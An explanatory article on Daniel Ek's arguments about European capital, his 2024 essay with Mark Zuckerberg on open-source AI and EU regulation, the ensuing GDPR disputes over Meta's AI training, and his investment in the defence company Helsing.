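# Daniel Ek on open-source AI, EU regulation and investment in military AI

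## Daniel Ek's career and his argument about Europe

Daniel Ek is a Swedish entrepreneur who co-founded the music streaming company Spotify in 2006 and was its chief executive until the end of 2025. He is now its executive chairman. He also invests in European technology companies, including Helsing, a German maker of military AI and drones. Several bands have taken their music off Spotify in protest at that investment. Since 2020, Ek has publicly argued that Europe should build far more large technology companies.

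### Spotify, Prima Materia and other ventures

Ek grew up in a Stockholm suburb and taught himself to program as a child. By 18 he had 25 people working for his web design business, according to Rowan (2021) in *Daniel Ek revolutionizes audio consumption*. He and Martin Lorentzon started Spotify when piracy had cut deeply into record sales. They bet that listeners would give up illegal downloads for a legal service that was just as easy to use and was funded by subscriptions and advertising, according to Reuters' *Spotify founder Daniel Ek's next act*.

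Spotify recommends music using AI that looks for patterns in what people play and picks songs for each listener. Discover Weekly, its personalised playlist, came out of a "hack week", when employees build whatever product they would like to exist. Ek told Rowan that he had wanted to kill the idea, but that it became one of the company's biggest successes.

On 1 January 2026 Ek handed the job of Spotify's chief executive to Alex Norström and Gustav Söderström, who had largely run the company as co-presidents since 2023. He kept a good deal of power as executive chairman. The two report to him, and Spotify (2025) said he would decide where the company's capital goes and plan its long-term future.

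Ek began investing seriously in September 2020, when he pledged €1 billion of his own money over ten years to European "moonshots", meaning ambitious companies in fields such as machine learning, biotechnology, materials and energy. In a talk covered by Music Business Worldwide's *Daniel Ek* (2020), he said it would be hypocritical to promote entrepreneurship and not invest in it personally. Bloomberg's *Spotify’s Ek Builds ‘Insane’ $1 Billion Bet on Early Tech* (2022) estimates that the sum was about a third of his fortune. He set up a firm called Prima Materia with Shakil Khan, an early backer of Spotify, to invest the money. The firm started work in February 2021. In its first year it invested in a green-steel startup and in funds for AI, life sciences and climate technology, and in November it committed €100 million to Helsing.

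Ek also co-founded Neko Health, which sells preventive body scans and had carried out more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to the CEOInterviews.AI profile *Daniel Ek* (2026). In November 2026, anonymous sources told Bloomberg that he had joined Europa Fusion Industries, a London fusion startup. His spokesperson declined to comment, and Hannasdotter (*Spotify-grundaren Daniel Ek uppges arbeta med nytt fusionsbolag*, 2026) found no mention of him in the company's filings.

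Several terms recur in Ek's arguments and the replies to them. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its weights, the numerical parameters it learns in training, are public. The term applies whatever the licence terms and even if the training data is secret. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on the use of personal data. It has applied since 2018, and national authorities enforce it. The AI Act is the EU's law on AI systems and general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Autonomy in a weapon is the ability to carry out steps such as navigating or tracking a target without a human operator. A drone may perform some steps autonomously and need an operator for others.

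### Large companies and research

Ek set out his view of Europe at length in *Spotify CEO Daniel Ek* (2025), a podcast interview with Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of the German publisher Axel Springer. He disliked the common description of Europe as the museum of the world. He argued that Europe has the talent but has built too few big software companies, because it spends too little on research and Europeans worry too much about failing. He said it also has enough savings to fix this.

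Ek's argument starts with growth. Europe's economy has grown more slowly than America's over the past twenty years, and he attributes "pretty much all" of the American lead to spending on software research and development. He gave Döpfner no figures for this, and the claim is too strong, because total growth also depends on population, which has grown faster in the US. He supported his claim about talent with examples, naming ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print advanced computer chips, the financial app Revolut and the German rocket company Isar Aerospace. These show that Europeans can build important technology companies, but only Revolut is a software business, which fits his narrower claim that Europe falls short in software and internet companies.

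Ek has given different explanations over time for why those companies stayed small. In 2020 he blamed founders who sell out early to big non-European buyers, and told them "don't sell early". A year later he told Rowan that Europe was two decades behind mature ecosystems such as Silicon Valley and needed patience to catch up. In Founders Forum Group's *Spotify’s Daniel Ek* (2024), he called for a level playing field and argued that the Big Tech firms could do more to help European startups grow. He recalled that when he founded Spotify, the market was expanding so fast that companies had less need to fight over shares of it. These explanations can all be true, but they call for different remedies. More European capital would give founders an alternative to an American buyer, but it would do little about the market power of Google or Apple.

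Ek's complaint about research covers science, public research and corporate R&D, and he traces the problem to historical changes. He told Döpfner that in the early twentieth century, banks took risks on new businesses and governments put money into research. In his account, regulation then made banks more cautious, venture capital took over part of their role, and stock markets came to reward companies that use little capital, which discourages long research projects. He argues that Europe did not adapt to these changes.

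Most of these changes also happened in the US, so they cannot by themselves explain why Europe fell behind it. The explanation depends mainly on the last step, in which America replaced the risk-taking bank with a large venture capital industry and Europe built a much smaller one. This is why Ek's argument moves from research to savings. It leaves the public half of his complaint without a remedy, since venture funds rarely pay for basic science.

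Ek's own career is some evidence for public investment. He told Rowan that he doubted Spotify could have succeeded had he been born in America. His first reason was the fast fibre-optic connection that the Swedish government had paid for in the late 1990s. His second was that piracy had damaged the Swedish record business so badly that the labels had little to lose by trying streaming.

### Fear of failure and the Swedish safety net

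Döpfner suggested to Ek that a European who fails in business is finished, while an American gets a second try. Ek agreed that mentality was one of the biggest barriers. In his view, Europeans too often assume that one person's economic gain must be another's loss, and they overestimate the risks and underestimate the potential benefits. He said that after twenty years at Spotify he mostly regretted what investors call errors of omission (good things one failed to do) rather than errors of commission (bad things one did).

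The distinction has some mathematics behind it. An investor in a startup can lose no more than the stake, but may earn it back a hundred times. If an investor puts equal amounts into ten startups, nine fail and the tenth returns thirty times the money, the portfolio triples, and avoiding all ten would have meant missing that gain. A founder can't spread the risk this way, having only one company at a time, so the consequences of failing matter a great deal to the founder.

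Ek credits the Swedish social model with making it easier for him to take risks. His mother worked in a kindergarten and the family had little money, but he knew that if he failed he could go home to her or, at worst, live on welfare. He came close to applying for it during one spell without work. With that safety net, he thought he had far more to gain than to lose by starting Spotify. American entrepreneurs, he said, often describe success as their only option because failure would put them on the street.

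Ek's experience is a single, untypical case. Before Spotify he had already made money from building websites and selling companies, and he and Lorentzon put their own funds into the new business. In *Daniel Ek, Spotify* (2026), a re-posted talk whose figures date it to about 2012, he gave a simpler reason for never having feared failure, which was that he could study or take a job if plan A went wrong. A skilled programmer has that fallback in most rich countries. He also says that Europe has too few risk-takers, although it should have plenty if a welfare state makes people bolder. Both claims can be true only if something else holds Europeans back, such as the stigma of a failed company, which welfare payments don't remove.

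Ek told Döpfner that he did not know how to change the culture, but suggested that the media report more successes. The culture may already be changing. In 2021 Ek told Rowan that when he started out, people at parties would ask what his day job was, but that founding a company had since become "maybe the thing to try".

### One per cent of Europe's savings

Ek told Döpfner that Europe has 33 trillion in savings "sitting on the sidelines", about ten times as much as the US. He said that moving 1% of it into venture capital would more than double the European venture industry.

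The first number, €33 trillion in private savings, is sound. Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, used it in a report for EU leaders in April 2024. *EU Needs to Unlock €33 Trillion in Private Savings* (Basar, 2024) covered the report at the time. *EU savers need a single-market place to invest* (2024), an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, puts the financial savings of EU households at €33.5 trillion, more than twice the EU's yearly output.

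One per cent of €33 trillion is €330 billion. For comparison, the venture firm Atomico put investment in European technology companies at about $45 billion in 2024, or some €42 billion. What the 1% would do depends on how one reads it:

- As a single transfer, €330 billion equals almost eight years of investment at the 2024 rate. "More than double" is then an understatement.
- Spread over ten years, a usual lifetime for a venture fund, it comes to €33 billion a year. That would raise the yearly total by about 80%, a little short of doubling.
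- Döpfner recalled an earlier version of the idea, in which Europeans would save 1% less and invest the difference. EU households save about €1.4 trillion a year, according to Soler (2025), in *EU Commission unveils plan to channel €10 trillion of citizens' savings*. One per cent of that is €14 billion, enough to add a third.

The claim is therefore true of accumulated savings but not of the yearly flow. Both amounts are far larger than Ek's own pledge, which works out at €100 million a year, or about 0.2% of the 2024 total. When Ek announced the pledge, Kahn (2020) predicted in *Spotify's Daniel Ek wants to give €1 billion to Europe's tech startups* that the money would not help.

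The comparison with America is wrong. On the broadest measure, Americans have about three times as much as Europeans.

| Households | EU | US | EU relative to US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total financial assets | €33.5 trillion | €103 trillion | 0.3 times | Bruegel |
| Bank deposits | about €11.5 trillion | €14 trillion | 0.8 times | Bruegel |
| Share of assets in deposits | 34% | 14% | 2.4 times | Bruegel |
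| Saving per year | €1.4 trillion | €0.8 trillion | 1.75 times | Soler |

Europeans do save more each year than Americans and keep a much larger share of their wealth in the bank, but neither gap is close to ten to one. This correction doesn't affect Ek's proposal, because the 1% calculation uses only the European figure. It does refute the suggestion that Europe has a reserve of cash that America lacks.

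The phrase "on the sidelines" is doubtful too. Only about a third of the €33.5 trillion is in deposits, and much of the rest is already in pension funds, insurance policies, shares and investment funds. Banks also use deposits to fund mortgages and business loans. That objection is weaker than it looks, because when a saver buys into a venture fund and the fund pays a startup, the money moves to the startup's bank account and stays in the banking system. The investment does change who bears the loss if the startup fails.

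That is the harder obstacle, because people keep deposits to have money they can withdraw at any time and expect to get back in full, and a stake in a venture fund offers neither assurance. The Martens Centre's *Rich and Afraid* (2026), a paper from a centre-right think tank in Brussels, finds European wealth concentrated in property, deposits and government bonds, all of which savers see as safe. Savers have not been moving in the direction Ek wants, either. *European households still hold 40% of their financial wealth in bank deposits*, from the fund industry's trade body, EFAMA, shows the share in deposits rising from 37% in 2015 to 40% in 2025. EFAMA's members would gain from a shift into funds, but a rising deposit share is not the result they would have wanted.

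Ek's critics on this point mostly agree with his diagnosis. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) at the London School of Economics argued that Europe has enough savings but lacks a deep and lasting base of long-term risk capital to finance companies as they grow. On that view, the 1% would have to come through institutions that can wait ten years and absorb losses, such as pension funds, and Europe would first have to build more of them. The aim at least has official backing, since the European Commission announced a plan in March 2025 to steer up to €10 trillion of bank deposits towards investment.

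### Regulation and a common company form

Döpfner also asked whether regulation was a fundamental problem in Europe or an exaggerated one. Ek's position seems to have been mixed. The producers' summary, MD MEETS's *Spotify Founder Daniel Ek*, lists energy costs as a brake on competitiveness and "smart regulation in fintech" as an area where Europe can lead. In his account, bank rules are one of several causes of lost research funding.

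Most recently, on 10 September 2026, Ek signed an open letter calling for a European law to create EU Inc, a company form that would let a business incorporate once under a common framework and operate in all 27 member states. Tech.eu's *100 days to save EU Inc* (2026) lists him among the signatories, alongside Letta and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral. The Commission had presented the proposal in March and wanted agreement by the end of the year. Its plan included online incorporation within 48 hours and a European scheme for employee stock options. The signatories feared that the final text would be so diluted that nobody would use the new company form.

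The campaign behind the letter made five demands. Founders should be free to register in any member state without moving their operations there. The form should be open to every company, whatever its sector or size. There should be one central register in place of 27 linked ones, and employees should pay tax on stock options only when they sell the shares. Finally, national labour law should still apply where people work, and national taxes where the business activity takes place.

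The immediate cause of alarm was a draft by René Repasi, the German Social Democrat steering the proposal through the European Parliament. Hannasdotter (2026) reports in *Företagsledare varnar för att EU-lättnaden förhandlas bort* that the draft contains 246 amendments, including a numerical definition of a startup that excludes some industries, and that the campaign lists the central register as missing. The letter fills a gap in Ek's argument about savings, because extra capital is of limited use to a company that faces new company rules in each country it enters.

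Ek has been harsher about rules for AI. In October 2023 he told the Financial Times that any AI laws passed then would quickly become obsolete, according to *Spotify CEO Daniel Ek warns laws trying to regulate AI* (Hogg, 2023). The following August he and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, went further, arguing in a joint essay, *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI* (2024), that Europe risked falling behind because of incoherent and complex regulation.

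## The case for open-source AI and simpler EU rules

The joint essay appeared in The Economist on 21 August 2024, and Spotify republished it on its website. Zuckerberg and Ek did not number their steps, but the argument runs like this:

1. Open-source AI keeps power from collecting in a few large companies. It also lowers costs and gives institutions more control over their data.
2. Europe is well placed to use it, because it has more open-source developers than America.
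3. Overlapping rules, which regulators apply inconsistently, hold European developers back.
4. Governments should regulate known harms, but regulating the "theoretical harms" of new technologies in advance will stifle innovation.
5. The EU should therefore simplify its rules and enforce them more consistently.

Both of the essay's concrete examples of harm from regulation concern Meta. Regulators had delayed its plan to train AI on European users' posts, and it was about to withhold a new model from the EU. Meta had strategic reasons for giving away Llama, its family of open-weight models. According to The Decoder's *Meta and Spotify CEOs slam EU's AI rules*, Zuckerberg wanted to avoid depending on a few gatekeepers and to make Meta's AI a common platform, as Google had done with Android.

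Spotify had less at stake than Meta. Open models could give it cheaper tools for recommending music, but Ek and Zuckerberg didn't name any Spotify product that EU rules had delayed. Siegler (2024), in *Spotify & Meta Love Open Source AI and the DMA, Wait*, found it hard to tell whose views were whose in their essay. He guessed that Zuckerberg cared more about open source and Ek more about European technology. He also noticed a conflict that the essay leaves out. During Spotify's fight with Apple, Ek had championed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that puts special duties on the largest platforms, including Meta.

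The only law the essay names is the GDPR. Much of the press, including The Decoder, still read the essay as an attack on the AI Act, and ThePrint's headline on a Reuters report, *Meta, Spotify CEOs take aim at European AI regulations*, suggests the same reading. That reading is reasonable because the AI Act had entered into force three weeks earlier, and the complaint about theoretical harms fits it far better than a privacy law from 2018.

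### What counts as open source

Zuckerberg and Ek define open-source AI as models with public weights and a permissive licence. Meta's Llama had public weights, but its licence was only partly permissive. The licence for Llama 3.1, the current version at the time, let people use, change and redistribute the model for free, even commercially. But it banned some uses, including military ones, and required any company with more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for a separate licence. Spotify was just under that limit, with 626 million users in mid-2024, and passed 700 million in 2025.

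The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a stricter definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must release the weights, the code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. The data itself can stay private. Llama does not meet this definition because Meta limits its use and has not described its training data in that detail.

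Some of the essay's claims still hold under the looser definition. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep patient records in the building, even if it doesn't know what the model was trained on. The claim about power is weaker, because Llama's users could not rebuild the model and depended on Meta for the next version.

Meta later spent a year mixing open releases with proprietary ones, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026). On 10 August 2026 it returned to open models with Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, and said it planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model. Developers could keep whatever they had already downloaded, but they had no say in whether Meta would publish a successor.

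In a 6,500-word essay published with the launch, Zuckerberg still argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, but he now wanted American open models to be the best, ahead of China's. European businesses can benefit from such models, but they contribute less to technological sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to build and control important technology itself.

Zuckerberg and Ek gave no figures for the number of open-source developers, Europe's supposed advantage. There are good individual examples, such as Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer who wrote widely used software for running Llama on ordinary computers. But a large number of developers mainly helps Europe adapt models that others have made. Training a leading model also takes expensive chips, and Ek complains elsewhere about a shortage of capital.

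### Meta's training pause

Zuckerberg and Ek wrote that Meta had been told to delay training on adults' public posts "not because any law has been violated but because regulators haven't agreed". The Irish Data Protection Commission, which leads the EU's supervision of Meta because the company has its European base in Ireland, gave a fuller account in its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). Meta told the commission about its plan in March 2024. The commission raised "a number of issues" with the plan, and in June Meta said it would pause.

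Meanwhile the privacy group noyb (2024) had filed complaints in 11 European countries, asking for an urgent halt. The main dispute was about the legal basis for the training. Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. Consent is one. Another is "legitimate interest", which requires no consent but applies only if the company's interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned. Meta chose legitimate interest and offered users a form to object. noyb argued that:

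- the EU's top court had already rejected that ground for Meta's advertising
- the form was hard to find and asked people to give reasons
- Meta had admitted that it couldn't separate sensitive data, such as political opinions, for which legitimate interest is not available
- users apparently had no way to get their data removed after training.

Zuckerberg and Ek were right that no regulator had found a breach, but Meta had not started training, so regulators could only judge its plan. Norway's regulator had already called the plan's legality doubtful. noyb also disputed the claim that the pause deprived Europeans of AI. The Next Web's *Meta, Spotify CEOs slap down European officials for ‘stifling’ AI innovation* (2024) quoted its reply that Meta could launch in Europe if it asked people to agree.

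The complaint about disagreement among regulators has more support. In September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for a formal opinion on AI models. The commission said it wanted harmonisation and clarity across Europe (Data Protection Commission, 2024), which is close to what Ek and Zuckerberg had asked for. The GDPR is a regulation (the essay wrongly calls it a directive), so the same text already applies in every member state, but national authorities interpret and enforce it differently.

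### The open letter of September 2024

On 19 September 2024, a month after the essay, Ek and Zuckerberg signed an open letter, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*. Meta coordinated it, according to Ericsson's *Open letter* (2024). The 49 signatories included the heads of Ericsson, SAP, Klarna and thyssenkrupp, along with academic researchers and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Some had business ties to Meta, including EssilorLuxottica, which makes the Ray-Ban smart glasses with it. Nobody from Mistral signed, although it was Europe's best-known maker of open-weight models.

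The letter asked data regulators for "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions" that would let companies train AI on European data. The signatories wanted a "modern interpretation" of the GDPR that kept its underlying values. They warned that Europe would otherwise miss out on open models and on multimodal ones, which handle images and speech as well as text.

The letter is much narrower than the essay. It does not object to regulating theoretical harms, and its request could be met without changing any law. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Let data be used to train AI, EU urged*, said the letter was about data and was not meant to challenge the AI Act. Ek's signature is therefore poor evidence of his views on the Act.

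A European Commission spokesperson had already said that all companies in the EU were expected to obey data privacy rules, according to AFP's report on the letter in Fortune, *Spotify, Meta and others blast EU’s decision-making on AI and data privacy* (2024). The comment was apparently about Meta's pause in June.

### The regulators' answer and the court cases

In its December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that legitimate interest could justify training an AI model if the company passes a three-step test. The company must have a legitimate interest, the use of personal data must be necessary for it, and people's rights must not outweigh it. Regulators should also ask whether people could reasonably expect the use, given where they posted the data and whether it was public. Measures such as an easier way to object can tip the balance in the company's favour.

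That settled the general question in favour of companies like Meta, but left national authorities to decide each case. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues wrote in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that businesses welcomed the confirmation but had hoped for practical solutions and were only "partway there".

Meta revised its plan and began training on 27 May 2025, about eleven months after the pause. By the Irish commission's account, it had improved the objection form, given users more notice, and added measures to filter data and remove identifying details. The delay therefore gave users some protections that the original plan lacked. The right to object still matters. In October 2026, after Meta changed its terms for business accounts, *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) described European users whose objections Meta had approved,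 but the option did not appear for users in the US.

A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, had tried to stop the training. On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused an injunction, finding no breach of the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act on a preliminary review. In *AI hot mess*, the law professor Pesch (2025) argued that the court had relied too heavily on a one-page statement that the Irish commission issued the night before the hearing. Two people who attended, one of them involved on the consumer organisation's side, told her that the judges had also reversed the view they expressed in court. A second application, in Schleswig-Holstein, failed in August because that court saw no urgency.

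Neither ruling decided whether the training was lawful. noyb's *Meta AI* (2025) notes that an injunction requires more proof than an ordinary case. Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, still thought the training should stop and expected the EU's top court to decide, according to Computer Weekly's *Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe’s highest court*. So Meta could proceed, but without the legal certainty that the letter's signatories wanted.

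The essay's other specific prediction was that Meta would not be able to release its multimodal Llama in Europe, and Meta did withhold it. The licence terms for the multimodal models in Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, and for those in Llama 4, released in April 2025, gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. People in the EU could still use products that others had built with the models. In a statement written before the Cologne hearing and reported by Computer Weekly, Meta policy director Semjon Rens said that EU regulation had delayed the company's most advanced Llama model by six to 18 months.

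However, no regulator had banned these models, so the prediction came true through Meta's own decision. Zuckerberg and Ek's warning that European organisations would lose access to the latest open-source technology was also too broad. In the same month as Llama 3.2, the French company Mistral, which has to follow the same EU rules, released Pixtral, an open-weight model that can process images. Its licence had no European exclusion.

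### Regulating harms in advance

The AI Act already regulates open models more lightly than closed ones. Makers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model, but makers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Decoder suggested that Zuckerberg and Ek might want to avoid disclosing training data, but Meta would still have had to publish the training summary under the exemption.

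A model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it was promoting in 2024. In 2025 the Commission also issued guidance that a licence with limits based on user numbers does not count as open source. Meta's model would therefore have failed on both grounds, while a small startup's modest model under a standard open licence would qualify.

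The main safety argument for acting early is that nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. A company can switch off or fix a model that runs only on its own servers, but users of an open-weight model can train away its refusals and keep the altered version. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the inability to recall weights as a reason for delaying an open-weight model.

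OpenAI tested the danger before releasing that model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. It still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and added little to what other open models could already do, which supported releasing it. But the finding depends on open models being well behind closed ones, and by August 2026 Nolan described Chinese open models as "uncomfortably close to the American frontier".

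Developers can build some protection into a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed text on dangerous biology from the training data of several small models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, but could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Like OpenAI's test, this safeguard works only if the developer applies it before release, when the harm is still what Ek and Zuckerberg call theoretical.

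Defenders of open models reply that openness also has safety benefits. Outside researchers can inspect a model without its maker's permission, and competition limits the power of any one company. Researchers have extracted personal contact details and other training data from language models, including Llama. Pesch notes that they have done this with closed models as well, so open weights help such research but are not always necessary for it. These benefits are a good reason to leave most open models alone, but they do not settle what a regulator should do about a model that tests show to be dangerous.

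Siegler objected for a different reason, arguing that Ek's distinction was self-serving because it allowed regulation of Apple, as a known harm, but not of AI, whose harms it treated as theoretical. He wrote that the EU would say it should have regulated Apple before the harm became known. Ek has a partial defence, because Spotify had complained about Apple's conduct for years before the Digital Markets Act took effect. But a new technology has no such record, and waiting for one before deciding whether to regulate is a bad approach if the harm could be large and irreversible.

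### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has since moved towards the simpler rules that Ek and Zuckerberg wanted. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving for businesses at €5 billion by 2029. The changes to the AI Act have been in force since July 2026 and postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

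The GDPR part is not yet law. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position. A new Article 88bis would state that companies may use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many companies already rely on legitimate interest, but the legality of doing so is disputed, and the article would write this basis into law, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). People would keep the right to object, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

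The Council also rejected the Commission's proposal for a narrower definition of personal data. Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business federation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. Privacy campaigners dislike the text for the opposite reason. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans and says Germany supported it. Rudl, however, reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia, and had wanted its effects assessed first.

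noyb's argument about competition bears directly on the essay. It expects the change to help mainly the American giants, because they have collected far more data on Europeans than any European company has. If so, simpler rules would work against the aim of spreading power. The effect could also go the other way. The chief lawyer of a large European AI company told Computer Weekly that Americans go ahead in a grey area and ask forgiveness later, while his company simply stays out. Clear permission would help cautious companies like his most, but it would not give them Meta's two decades of posts.

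The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides must then negotiate a final text. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart.

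## Helsing and Ek's case for military AI

Ek has followed his own advice about European capital most visibly by investing in Helsing. Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded the company in Munich in 2021 to supply democratic governments with AI for defence. That November, three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Prima Materia provided €100 million of a €102.5 million funding round, and Ek joined the board.

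### Funding and ownership

Helsing has raised four more rounds since then. The 2021 figures come from Munich Startup's *Helsing* and the 2023 figures from the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The amounts and investors for the later rounds come from the company's own releases, Helsing (2025) and Helsing (2026). The 2024 and 2025 valuations come from Sraders (2025), in *Defence unicorn Helsing raises €600m led by Daniel Ek’s Prima Materia*.

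| Round | Amount | Valuation | Prima Materia's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | €102.5 million | over €400 million | invested €100 million |
| September 2023 | €209 million | not given | took part |
| July 2024 | €450 million | about €5 billion | not among the named investors |
| June 2025 | €600 million | €12 billion | led the round |
| July 2026 | $1.8 billion | $18 billion | not among the named participants |

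Prima Materia, Saab and several venture firms together invested €600 million in the 2025 round. Some reports, including Espreso's *Spotify founder Daniel Ek invests €600 million in German startup* (2025), wrongly credit Ek with the whole amount.

Reports also conflict on whether Prima Materia invested in 2026. Airforce Technology lists it among the participants, while Lunden (2026), in *Helsing is now Europe's biggest defence tech startup*, says it stayed out. Helsing's release supports Lunden, since it lists ten participants and mentions Prima Materia only in a separate sentence about existing investors. But the list begins with "including", so the release does not rule out a smaller contribution.

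Ek now chairs Helsing's board jointly with Tom Enders, a former head of Airbus. Prima Materia reportedly owns about 17% of the company, a stake that *Daniel Eks drönare används skarpt i Ukraina* (Andersen, 2026) values at 30 to 34 billion kronor, or roughly $3 billion. It is unclear whether the 17% figure predates the July round. If it does, and Prima Materia bought no shares in that round, its stake would have fallen to about 15%.

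### From software to weapons

Helsing's first product was software that combined data from cameras, radar and other sensors into one picture of the battlefield. Munich Startup reported in 2021 that the AI was meant to help officers analyse a situation, not to identify targets itself. A year later, when the company agreed to partner with the arms maker Rheinmetall, Scherf still described Helsing as "focused purely on software and AI", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Daniel Ek poured €100m into Helsing AI last year*.

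That changed at the end of 2024, when Helsing began producing strike drones, also called loitering munitions, which destroy a target by flying into it. In 2025 it bought the aircraft maker Grob. Helsing is now developing an autonomous combat aircraft, the CA-1, and Airforce Technology reports that the armed version should first fly in early 2027.

Helsing still sells software. According to Stan (2026), in *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract*, Germany was preparing in June 2026 to give the company a €580 million contract for a "combat cloud", a network linking aircraft and other systems. The network was part of the failed European fighter project FCAS, and Germany wanted to keep it.

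On 11 November 2026 Helsing launched Clarity, a rival to Maven, the targeting system that the American firm Palantir supplies to the Pentagon and NATO. Clarity runs hundreds of AI agents that search drone, satellite and sensor data for military assets and show them to an operator. The operator reviews the evidence, chooses what to attack and authorises each hand-off to a weapon, and the system logs the name of whoever decided. Helsing did not disclose whether any armed forces use Clarity yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’*), but Stenlund (2026) reports tests in Ukraine in *Helsing utmanar Palantir med nytt militärsystem*. The company now advertises its AI's ability to find targets, which the AI was not supposed to do in 2021.

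Four sources told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that Helsing was considering buying Destinus, a Dutch company whose Ruta cruise missiles Ukraine uses. According to Colliander (2026), in *Daniel Eks försvarsbolag uppges sikta på sitt största förvärv hittills*, neither company has confirmed this and it is unclear how far the talks have gone. Helsing invested in Destinus in October and agreed to build Ruta with it in Germany. Experts told Handelsblatt that Destinus was worth $3 billion to $6 billion, which would make this by far Helsing's largest purchase. The deal would also complicate a joint venture that Destinus announced with Rheinmetall in April.

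### Ek's argument

Ek's reasons for backing Helsing changed between 2021 and 2025. In a 2021 statement, he presented the company as a chance for Europe to lead in building AI "in an ethical, transparent, and responsible manner" and did not mention a military threat. By June 2025 he was talking mainly about war. He told the Financial Times that the world was "being tested in more ways than ever before", and that it was "AI, mass and autonomy that is driving the new battlefield". In Helsing's release, he said that Europe urgently needed to invest in advanced technology for its "strategic autonomy" and described the investment in Helsing as a commitment to Europe's technological sovereignty.

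The argument in these statements is that Europe is under threat, that large numbers of AI-guided weapons now decide battles, and that Europe must therefore own the technology. The investment also rests on the assumption that private money can supply it faster than the usual government programme. Ek left this assumption mostly implicit, but Scherf stated it openly in 2022, when he said that Helsing funded its own product development.

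The threat from Russia is the easiest premise to support. In February 2025 Alexandr Burilkov and Guntram Wolff, in a paper for Bruegel and the Kiel Institute, cited government assessments that Russia could be ready to attack an EU country within three to ten years. They estimated that Europe would need some 300,000 more troops and €250 billion more a year to defend itself without the US. NATO's European members spent about three times as much on their armed forces as Russia did in 2024, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. That gives some reason for doubt, but a dollar buys far more in Russia, and Europe's spending is split between many separate armies. It is less clear how far the threat supports the case for Helsing in particular, since much of what Burilkov and Wolff found missing was soldiers, tanks and artillery, which Helsing does not supply.

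Ek's claim about the battlefield is partly right. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged and destroyed in Ukraine. That is strong evidence for the importance of mass, but weaker evidence for that of AI and autonomy, because human pilots steered most of those drones all the way to the target. Watling and Reynolds also found that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones missed, and that drones worked best with artillery.

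Autonomy matters mainly because of jamming. A pilot needs a radio link to the drone, and the enemy can jam it in the last seconds of the flight. A drone that can track the target by itself can still finish the attack. Both armies also steer drones through long fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed and don't require AI. But the cable limits the range, so these drones can't replace one meant to fly 100 km.

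Some analysts doubt that any single technology decides wars. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in 2023 that results in Ukraine still depended heavily on how well troops used cover, spread out and coordinated their weapons. He wrote this before drones were as numerous as they are now. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, whose ministry is buying the HX-2, also warned that drones might not stay dominant, according to Defence Industry Europe's *German parliament approves €540 million loitering munition systems procurement*.

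Europe's dependence on American weapons supports Ek's argument about ownership. By SIPRI's count, European NATO members got 64% of their imported arms from the US in 2020–24. Clarity is an example of how European control can work in practice, since it runs on the customer's own servers and can connect to weapons from any maker.

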